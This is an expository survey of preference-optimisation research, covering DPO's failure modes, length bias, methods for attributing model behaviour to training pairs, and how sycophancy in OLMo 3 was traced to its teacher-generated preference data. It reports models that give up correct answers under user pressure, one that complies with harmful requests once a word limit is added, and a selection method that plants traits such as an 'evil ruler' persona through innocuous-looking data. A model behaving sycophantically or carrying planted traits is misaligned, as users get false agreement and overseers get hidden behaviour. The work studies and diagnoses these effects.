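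The example is artificial because it includes a response with zero probability under the reference model, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined for such a response. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, one of them correct for each prompt. They trained small neural networks on comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response that appeared in none of the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated some of the missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it samples responses from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to any response the policy has started to produce.

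With language models, the damage depended heavily on how well the data suited the starting model. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. Much of the apparent defect in the loss was therefore a mismatch between the loss and this particular dataset.

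Later theory has largely replaced the 2024 argument. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, DPO's best policy is the exact solution for Pukdee and colleagues' score, log(p₊/p₋), which compares a response's probability among the chosen responses with its probability among the rejected ones. A response that appears in neither group has no ratio, so nothing in the loss directly raises or lowers its probability. One of the paper's theorems states that this probability stays exactly the same. That can hold only if updates to other responses don't affect it, but in a neural network they do, because all responses share the same weights. The rise from 0.11 to 0.23 is better understood as a side effect of those updates, which no comparison corrected. Covering every response isn't a complete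 solution either, since the reference model in Gopalan and colleagues' example produced all three.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The gap grows from 0 to ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so the loss falls, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It complicates attribution because the policy could learn a habit that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected responses.

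Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the effect to the form of the penalty. For each response, the KL divergence includes a term

π_ref(y|x) · t log t, where t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The penalty summed over all possible responses is lowest when every t equals 1, because the probabilities must add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises only the responses in the dataset. Each of those terms is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the data earns at least as high a reward as the responses in it, the best policy for the weaker objective cuts every response in the data, including the chosen ones, to 37% of its former probability or less. The proof also explains Xu and colleagues' finding more generally, because it shows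 that the loss alone doesn't guarantee any penalty on responses outside the data.

They fix this by replacing t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate β for each response. When a response's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

They tested it by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes over the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but 34.7% of the time after four. The SquaredPO model's win rate stayed at about 51% throughout.

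SquaredPO reduced the displacement but did not stop it, and the researchers prove only that their condition is necessary. They used a very weak penalty (β = 0.01) that they had not tuned for SquaredPO. The two methods performed about equally well after the first pass, when most developers would have stopped. A fall in the probability of a chosen response isn't always harmful, because the model may be giving the same content in other words. To find out whether displacement causes a particular bias, researchers would have to sample new answers and see what replaced the old ones.

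### Does the DPO loss favour long answers?

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is also a sum:

r̂(x, y) = β · Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token)), over all tokens in y

DPO scores a response by summing a log-probability ratio for each token, so a longer response has more terms in the sum. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes DPO favour long answers, in addition to any effect of longer chosen responses in the data.

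Suppose training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.05, in good and bad answers alike, perhaps because the model now assigns higher probability to the dataset's general style. With β = 0.1, a 300-token response gains an implicit reward of 1.5 and a 100-token response gains 0.5. This difference gives the long response a 73% predicted chance of winning, although the model has learned nothing about quality. If the log-ratios fall instead, as under likelihood displacement, the long response's implicit reward drops further, which favors the short one. Lu and colleagues don't discuss that case.

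The sum itself is correct. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, DPO reaches the exact solution, in which length has no effect beyond what the annotators' preferences give it. Real training always falls short of that solution, and any further effect of length must come from this shortfall.

Lu and colleagues' alternative, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer response to match the length of the shorter one, and sums over only those tokens. In the example, both responses then gain 0.5 and the false preference disappears.

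To separate the loss from the data, they extracted two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each set with both losses. These are the average scores on five benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 49.7:

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
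| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The data is the same within each row, so the nine-point difference in the middle row comes from the loss. Training only on pairs with shorter chosen responses greatly lowered the average under DPO but left it unchanged under SamPO. With longer chosen responses, the choice of loss made almost no difference. Comparing rows is less informative, because pairs with shorter chosen responses probably differ from the others in content too.

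The benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, but Lu and colleagues also compared the answer lengths of models trained on the full dataset. Tulu 2's average answer grew from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 339 with SamPO. Changing the loss removed 33 of the 110 extra tokens, or 30%. The other 77 appeared even though SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens, so they probably come more from the data. This split is rough because SamPO sums fewer tokens, which also changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy.

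The effect on length also varies between models and tasks. Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers stayed almost the same length under DPO (421 tokens before and 422 after). A smaller model wrote longer summaries of Reddit posts with SamPO (70 tokens) than with DPO (54 tokens).

Training on pairs of equal length would be a cleaner test, because SamPO and DPO are then the same loss and the chosen responses aren't longer than the rejected ones. If answers still grew, neither explanation could account for it.

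### Changing only the objective

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, using the same data and starting models. The researchers planted a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers, in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They tested 162 trained models, covering nine patterns, both percentages, the three methods and three sizes of Llama model.

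The most robust method varied from test to test. Accuracy fell most on questions about a document, when "no answer" was the correct response in all the affected examples. As the share of affected examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with SFT, from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO, and from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO. In maths, a planted word hardly affected any of the three methods. When the planted pattern restricted the correct answers to numbers from 1 to 5, SFT's accuracy even rose, from 53.8% to 64.3%.

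DPO probably changed the models very little, which may explain why its results were so steady. Its accuracy on the document questions was between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of the eight conditions, whatever the planted pattern. Shuieh and colleagues gave SFT three passes over the data at nearly seven times the learning rate, and DPO only one pass. A model that has learned little from its training data won't have learned the planted pattern either, so we can't tell from these results which objective is more robust.

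Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, avoided this problem by tuning each method separately. They compared DPO with seven related methods, using the same SFT model and preference pairs, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. For one method, ASFT, tuning β raised the win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 percentage points. Without that step, most of ASFT's shortfall would have looked like a flaw in its objective. Lu and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all their methods, so their claim that SamPO produces better models than its rivals needs retesting.

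After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on the summarisation task, and ASFT won 87%. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, there was again no clear winner. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods did differ. Four of them, including DPO, are pairwise: their loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The other four are pointwise, and push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, the pairwise methods won 19.0–21.5% of comparisons and the pointwise methods 13.5–17.3%. If the eight methods were divided into two groups of four at random, the first group would contain the four highest scores once in 70 times (p = 0.014). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B.

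Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste model capacity by continuing to adjust scores on pairs the model already ranks correctly. These adjustments can shift all the scores for a prompt without improving their order. Pointwise and pairwise methods would then differ only on tasks of moderate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and neither method works well on very hard ones. Small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it is still unclear whether removing the prompt-wide shifts is useful.

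In these results, the choice of objective affected win rates less than preference optimisation itself did. The 8-billion-parameter model won only 2.6% of ArenaHard comparisons before preference optimisation, and even the weakest objective raised that by about 11 points. The best pairwise method scored 2.5 points higher than the worst, which is within the margin of error. Pairwise methods scored a few points higher than pointwise ones at some model sizes.

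But these are differences in quality as judged by GPT models, and two policies with the same win rate may differ in answer length or in how readily they agree with the user. Lu and colleagues' 33 tokens suggest that an objective can noticeably affect a particular habit, though they come from a comparison without separate tuning. The investigation of OLMo 3 compared seven objectives for sycophancy. For other habits, researchers could measure length, formatting and agreement directly in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned models. They should compare the models at equal KL divergence from the reference model as well as at their best settings, because the same β can produce very different optimisation pressure under different losses.

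## Can a bias be traced to particular training examples?

The experiments described so far change one link for the whole dataset, such as every label or the loss. If one suggests that a bias comes from the preference data, the developer will want to know which pairs are responsible. The DPO dataset for OLMo 2 7B has 378,000 pairs, too many to read, and leaving out each pair in turn would take 378,000 training runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways that need less computation to score pairs by how much they contribute to a behaviour.

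### What if one vote had counted for less?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. If we add a small extra weight ε to the loss on example d, the best parameters move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on d, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures its curvature. Where the average loss curves steeply, a single example moves the parameters less, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Deleting an example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

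In the egg example, 70 of 100 annotators picked the long answer, and the only parameter is the score gap, which training sets to 0.847. The gradient is −0.3 for a vote for the long answer and +0.7 for a vote for the short one, and the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The formula predicts that deleting one vote for the long answer lowers the gap by 0.014, and that deleting one for the short answer raises it by 0.033. Refitting the model to the other 99 votes gives almost the same changes, 0.014 and 0.034. The formula is much less reliable for large groups of votes. Summing the influences of all 30 votes for the short answer predicts a rise of 1.0, but without those votes the best-fitting gap is infinite.

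To study a behaviour, researchers collect validation pairs whose labels reflect what they want from the model, and calculate

influence(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

This is the rate at which the loss on the validation pairs changes as d gains weight. A positive influence means that d makes the model worse by the standard of the validation set. For the preference loss,

∇ℓ(d) = −σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

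The first factor is close to 1 when the model ranks a pair incorrectly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The second is a difference between two gradients, so whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel. For DPO, the implicit reward replaces r.

H⁻¹ is hard to compute because H has a row and a column for every trainable parameter. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained only 42 million added weights, but H would still have almost two quadrillion entries. They used DataInf, an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient to 65,000 numbers. Scoring 100,000 pairs then took about 11 hours.

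Gradient similarity is a cruder shortcut that ignores the curvature. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives a version for DPO, in which a pair scores highly if its chosen-minus-rejected gradient points the same way as the validation set's.

Calculating the exact influence in a large language model is infeasible, so nobody can check these approximations against it. The derivation also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. We therefore have to judge the scores by how well they work.

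### Looking for biased labels

Min and colleagues planted biased labels in a set of 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and tried to find them. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.2% to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version. For validation they used pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short, or helpful and free of sycophancy.

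The influence scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other statistical detectors. An AUROC of 0.71 is useful for deciding which pairs to recheck, but because so few labels were flipped, most of the flagged pairs are probably unflipped. The length results would also be worth comparing with those of a much simpler detector that ranks pairs by how much longer the chosen response is.

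The researchers then scored the original dataset, without planted labels, using the validation set of short answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs scored most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so deleting everything the method flags would lose good data.

These results depend heavily on the validation set. Fifty pairs were enough to detect the planted bias, but when Min and colleagues took the validation pairs from another dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.62. If short answers always win in the validation set, the method can find labels that conflict with that preference, but it can't show that the preference is right.

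### Comparing activations instead of gradients

Probe-based attribution compares the model's internal activations on different responses, without using gradients. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used it to trace a behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Both the SFT model and the DPO model refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT model still refused, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time.

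The researchers traced the change in four steps:

1. They found 150 harmful requests to which the DPO model gave a harmful answer only when the request included an instruction about form, while the SFT model stayed harmless either way.
2. They ran both models' answers through the SFT model and averaged the activations at one layer over each answer. They then subtracted the average for the SFT model's answer from that for the DPO model's. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
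3. For every preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

As a check, they added the probe to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more of the harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but hardly any more of those without one.

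In the highest-ranked pairs, the user had asked for something crude or harmful, often with detailed instructions on style, and the preferred response complied while the other refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Flipping their labels instead cut it by 78%, with a small drop in maths performance. At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a gradient-based method or an AI judge that scored toxicity, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge.

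GPT-4o graded the responses in this dataset, so its tendency to favour compliant responses is a plausible source of the behaviour. The researchers take the success of flipping as a sign that many labels were wrong. But flipping a pair trains the model to refuse, while deleting it only removes its effect on training, so we should expect flipping to have a larger effect even if the original labels were defensible.

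They got a still larger reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair that included a response from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the responses. If the 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the top 30,000. The 84% should therefore be compared with the reduction from dropping four other models, not with the 63%.

*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the validation examples in an influence function with a direction inside the model. It shows that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of this modified influence function.

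### Selecting pairs with a system prompt

Some preference data can teach a behaviour that no single pair displays. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show this with logit-linear selection. They describe the behaviour in a system prompt s, an instruction that the model reads before the user's prompt x, and give each pair the score

[log P(chosen | x, s) − log P(rejected | x, s)] − [log P(chosen | x) − log P(rejected | x)]

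Suppose the system prompt s is "Always respond in Spanish" and both responses are in English. If the prompt lowers the log probability of the chosen response by 15 and that of the rejected response by 16.5, the score is +1.5. The score is positive because the prompt shifts the model's preference towards the chosen response. The researchers divide the scores by length, keep the highest-scoring fraction of the pairs, and train another model on them without the system prompt.

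If we treat the model with the system prompt as the policy and the same model without it as the reference model, the score is the difference between the two DPO implicit rewards at β = 1. The selected pairs are therefore the ones whose labels a model following the instruction would already fit best. Training on those pairs with DPO pushes the new model towards behaving as if it had received the instruction.

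Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by representing each response and each system prompt as a vector, so that their dot product approximates the response's log probability. A typical pair points only slightly towards or away from any given behaviour. Suppose each selected pair contributes 0.01 in the direction of the behaviour and about 1 in a random direction. Over n pairs, the contributions to the behaviour grow in proportion to n, but the random ones grow only in proportion to √n. After 100 pairs, the total is 1 for the behaviour and about 10 for the random part. After 40,000 pairs, the totals are 400 and about 200.

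A model trained on pairs selected for Spanish started to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The method also produced a liking for a particular animal and an "evil ruler" persona, and it worked when the model that scored the pairs and the model trained on them came from different families. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes, also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that the researchers had first removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour.

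Sycophancy can be selected for in the same way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt describing sycophancy to choose 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. DPO on those pairs made a model more sycophantic than DPO on 25,000 random pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also does the reverse, starting from the selected pairs and recovering prompts that reflect the hidden trait.

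These experiments show that a subset of a dataset can teach a behaviour, but a model trained on the whole dataset may not have learned it from that subset, since the remaining pairs may cancel the subset's effect.

### Describing a whole dataset

All the methods above start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the dataset and look for what its labels reward. Sharma and colleagues did the same in their regression on hh-rlhf, but they chose their 23 features in advance, while Movva, Milli and colleagues derive theirs from the data.

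Movva and colleagues convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each difference from an average of four out of 32 learned features. A language model reads pairs with high values of a feature and describes the feature, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail to predict its values on other pairs. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

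These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
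| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena and hh-rlhf contain opposite preferences about refusals, so a developer who mixes them trains the model on conflicting signals. The examples suggest that annotators rejected responses mentioning sustainability because the topic had nothing to do with the question. Political opposition seems a less likely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

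Even without labels, the features show what a dataset can teach. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the two responses in a pair often differ in tone or in whether they answer at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several responses with deliberately different values, so the responses differ more in content.

On average, the features' improvement over chance in predicting the labels is about two-thirds of a reward model's, so they miss a good deal. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. The method is therefore better suited to finding a preference for slang than a preference for agreeing with false claims.

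### Removing the flagged pairs and training again

Researchers can test any of these methods by removing the flagged pairs, or flipping their labels, and retraining from the same starting point with the same settings. They then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. If the behaviour falls much further when they change the flagged pairs, those pairs contributed to it. Ideally they repeat both versions with several random seeds, because two training runs on identical data can differ.

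An experiment by Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, shows why the random comparison is needed. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and trained again:

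| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share that were financial advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, an influence approximation | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0% |

Even removing examples at random reduced misalignment by a quarter. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than comparing activations did, but removing the examples it selected reduced misalignment much less. Measuring how much a method helps therefore requires retraining the model without the examples it selects, not just counting the known bad examples it finds.

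When Rosser and Lee applied the same kinds of methods to a sample of OLMo 3's SFT data, removing the examples the methods ranked highest mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusals were the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", but removing the 10% that a method ranked highest did not stop the model telling users that their feelings were valid. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits, so the SFT data may have brought out tendencies the model already had. These runs trained the model by imitation rather than on preference pairs, and they used only 1% of the original data. But Blank and colleagues also failed to reduce sycophancy by filtering OLMo 3's preference pairs.

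The evidence is thinner for reward models. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the 10% of about 8,500 summary comparisons that looked most harmful. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity was no better than chance at finding harmful pairs, but better than the full influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance.

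Movva and colleagues got a much larger effect by flipping labels in LMArena. Their reward model, trained on the original labels, picked the right response on only 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Flipping the 1,000 pairs in which users had most clearly voted against a refusal raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Random flips would also weaken the unsafe preference, which might bring accuracy closer to 25%, but they would be very unlikely to raise it to 46.2%.

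### A correlation, a score and an effect

Suppose that annotators tend to choose flattering responses, that the pairs in which flattery won have high influence scores, and that a model trained without those pairs flatters users less. These findings concern different things, so they should not be treated as weaker and stronger versions of the same evidence.

A model does not necessarily learn a correlation in its training data. In MultiPref, the labels favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO barely changed how often the small model used Markdown. A dataset with no visible correlation can still cause a bias, as it did in the model that learned to answer in Spanish.

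A high influence score is a prediction about the model, and it can be high for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's habit of answering a nonsense prompt with a nonsense word, giving some early responses a bonus for containing the word. Nautiyal then tried to identify those responses. Of the responses that the best gradient methods flagged, 39–42% had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the nonsense word, worked about as well, because the bonus had made rewards vary more and steps with more varied rewards have larger gradients. When Nautiyal scored responses individually, the results changed from one random seed to the next.

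In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the responses that had received the bonus. The model's use of the nonsense word fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect.

A retraining result still applies only to the group removed and the data left behind. If 1,000 pairs produce a habit but any 500 of them would be enough, removing half leaves the habit in place, while removing all 1,000 eliminates it. Adding the flagged examples to a dataset that doesn't produce the habit helps detect such cases. Rosser and Lee did this for refusals, which returned when they added the flagged examples to the coding problems.

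Even a clear effect shows only which pairs are involved, not what is wrong with them. Either biased labels or confounded responses could produce it. As with ties, researchers would need the original annotators' judgments on counterfactual pairs to tell which did.

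## How was the rise of sycophancy in OLMo 3 traced to its source?

The Allen Institute published OLMo 3's checkpoints, preference pairs and training settings, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat a training stage with one thing changed. This gave researchers a rare chance to trace a bias back through the whole training process. Blank and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model.

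Their test has two turns. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Some appeal to an expert or a textbook, but none names a different answer. The score is the share of replies in which the model switches to a wrong answer. To keep differences in knowledge from affecting the comparison, they used 1,000 questions that all 49 tested models had answered correctly. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met that condition, so the scores describe how models handle pressure on easy questions.

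### A rise at the DPO stage

The SFT checkpoint gave in 12.5% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 31.6%, and the final model, after RLVR, 33.0%. Nearly all of the rise therefore came during DPO, and RLVR did not reverse it.

Scores on other tests of sycophancy rose only slightly at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three such tests on the same checkpoints in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Between SFT and DPO, the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer under a series of rebuttals rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Agreement with the user's stated opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8%, and a score for protecting the user's self-image when giving advice rose from 83.9% to 87.9%. Agreement with opinions then rose another 11.7 points during RLVR. They conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT.

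Opinions and personal advice differ enough from factual questions that these results need not conflict with the 12.5% and 31.6%. The rebuttal test is much closer to Blank and colleagues' own, and the most likely reason for the disagreement there is the wording. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals seem to propose another answer, and the later ones add justifications and citations. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong answer. OLMo 3 gave in to those 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so there was almost no room for the rate to rise. DPO's effect was therefore narrower than "sycophancy" suggests. The model became much more likely to drop a correct answer when the user merely says that it is wrong.

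### One strong teacher and one weak one

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the DPO data, which contain about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses. The practice of always choosing the larger model's response comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can improve even when the chosen responses are weak, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 come from longer conversations.

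Blank and colleagues went back to the SFT checkpoint and trained it again in several ways:

| Training after SFT | Gives in to an objection |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the pairs (the released model) | 31.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses from all the pairs | 21.3% |

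(In the text of their paper, the figure for the Qwen3 pairs is 35%.)

The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original rise in sycophancy, while the Qwen3 pairs alone produced a larger rise than the original. But the GPT-judged pairs also contrast responses from strong and weak models. OLMo 3's developers had found that pairs from uniformly good models taught little, so they included responses from weaker models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one. This contrast could explain why the GPT-judged pairs raised sycophancy at all.

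The Qwen3 pairs differ in that the contrast is the same every time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out what follows. Suppose the strong teacher's responses have some feature with probability p_c and the weak teacher's with probability p_r. If the same two teachers write every pair, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

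½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose a strong teacher uses bold text in 80% of its responses and a weak one uses it in 30%. If the strong teacher always writes the chosen response and the weak one the rejected response, bold text predicts the label with 75% accuracy, however many pairs the developer collects. With a large pool of teachers, the teacher that uses more bold text writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the differences partly cancel. When Curci and colleagues generated pairs with the same two Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer 81% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset with many teachers and an AI judge. If one teacher in a fixed pair gave in more readily than the other, that difference would likewise always favour the same side.

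### Changing the teachers and reversing the labels

On the two-turn test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. To see whether this difference mattered, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from the Qwen3 pairs and had other teachers write the responses. They used nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, paired within each family, and trained 15 new students.

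They predicted each student's sycophancy from

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in. The formula has the same form as Pukdee and colleagues' score, log(p₊/p₋), with the teachers' rates of giving in as a rough substitute for the probabilities of their responses. It gives 3.1 for the original pair and 0 for two equally sycophantic teachers. It accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between students (R² = 0.76).

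Reversing the labels is the simplest of these experiments and perhaps the most persuasive. The prompts, responses, starting model and loss stayed the same, and only the winner of each pair changed. The rate fell from 38.1% to 0.6%, far below the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%. If extra training or exposure to the prompts had caused the rise, reversing the labels would have made little difference.

Reversing the labels affected more than sycophancy, though. The reversed model had learned to prefer the responses of a very weak model, and its MMLU accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels. Part of the gap came from long answers that reached the length limit before giving a letter. When the user named a wrong answer, the reversed model still gave in 82% of the time.

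Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, provides a check on whether the result is peculiar to OLMo 3. All its preference pairs are GPT-judged, and its rate of giving in fell during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write new responses. After DPO on these pairs, the model gave in 27.0% of the time. So DPO on these prompts doesn't make a model more sycophantic unless the responses supply the right contrast. (The new pairs replaced the judge's labels as well as the responses, so this comparison can't separate the two.)

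Tülu 3 is also a useful test for objections that name a wrong answer, because its SFT checkpoint gave in to them 71.4% of the time, so the rate could still rise. After training on the Qwen3 pairs, the rate fell to 59.7%. This fits the explanation based on the teachers, since the two Qwen3 models gave in to such objections at similar rates, 54.0% for the large one and 59.1% for the small one.

### Contrast or imitation?

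The student trained on the Qwen3 pairs gave in almost three times as often as the teacher whose responses it had learned to prefer. Learning to exaggerate the difference between the two teachers could produce this gap, while copying the preferred teacher would not obviously do so.

Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone to separate the effect of imitation from that of contrast. The rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. Imitation therefore has some effect, which is puzzling because 21.3% is well above Qwen3-32B's own rate. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT run used five times DPO's learning rate.

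*Olmo 3* reports an even sharper contrast for capabilities. In the Think model, a sibling trained to reason at length, further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO that preferred those responses to Qwen3-0.6B's raised it to 72.9. Apparently the model could no longer improve by imitating Qwen3-32B's responses, but it could still learn from comparing them with Qwen3-0.6B's.

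Six other objectives that learn from both good and bad responses gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, so the particular form of the DPO loss is not responsible. The ranking of the six means little, because the researchers did not tune each objective for this test and the model with the highest rate gave no readable answer in almost half of its second turns.

### No sycophantic examples to remove

A model could learn to give in to users from pairs in which the chosen response gives in. Only 4% of the OLMo 3 pairs have more than one turn, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one is better only in its writing or completeness. None shows a model abandoning a correct answer.

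The model might instead have learned a general habit of agreeing, as in Shapira and colleagues' account, where annotators' preference for agreement enters the reward. Blank and colleagues tested this by having an AI judge grade how far each response endorsed the user's position, without telling it which response had been chosen. About 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

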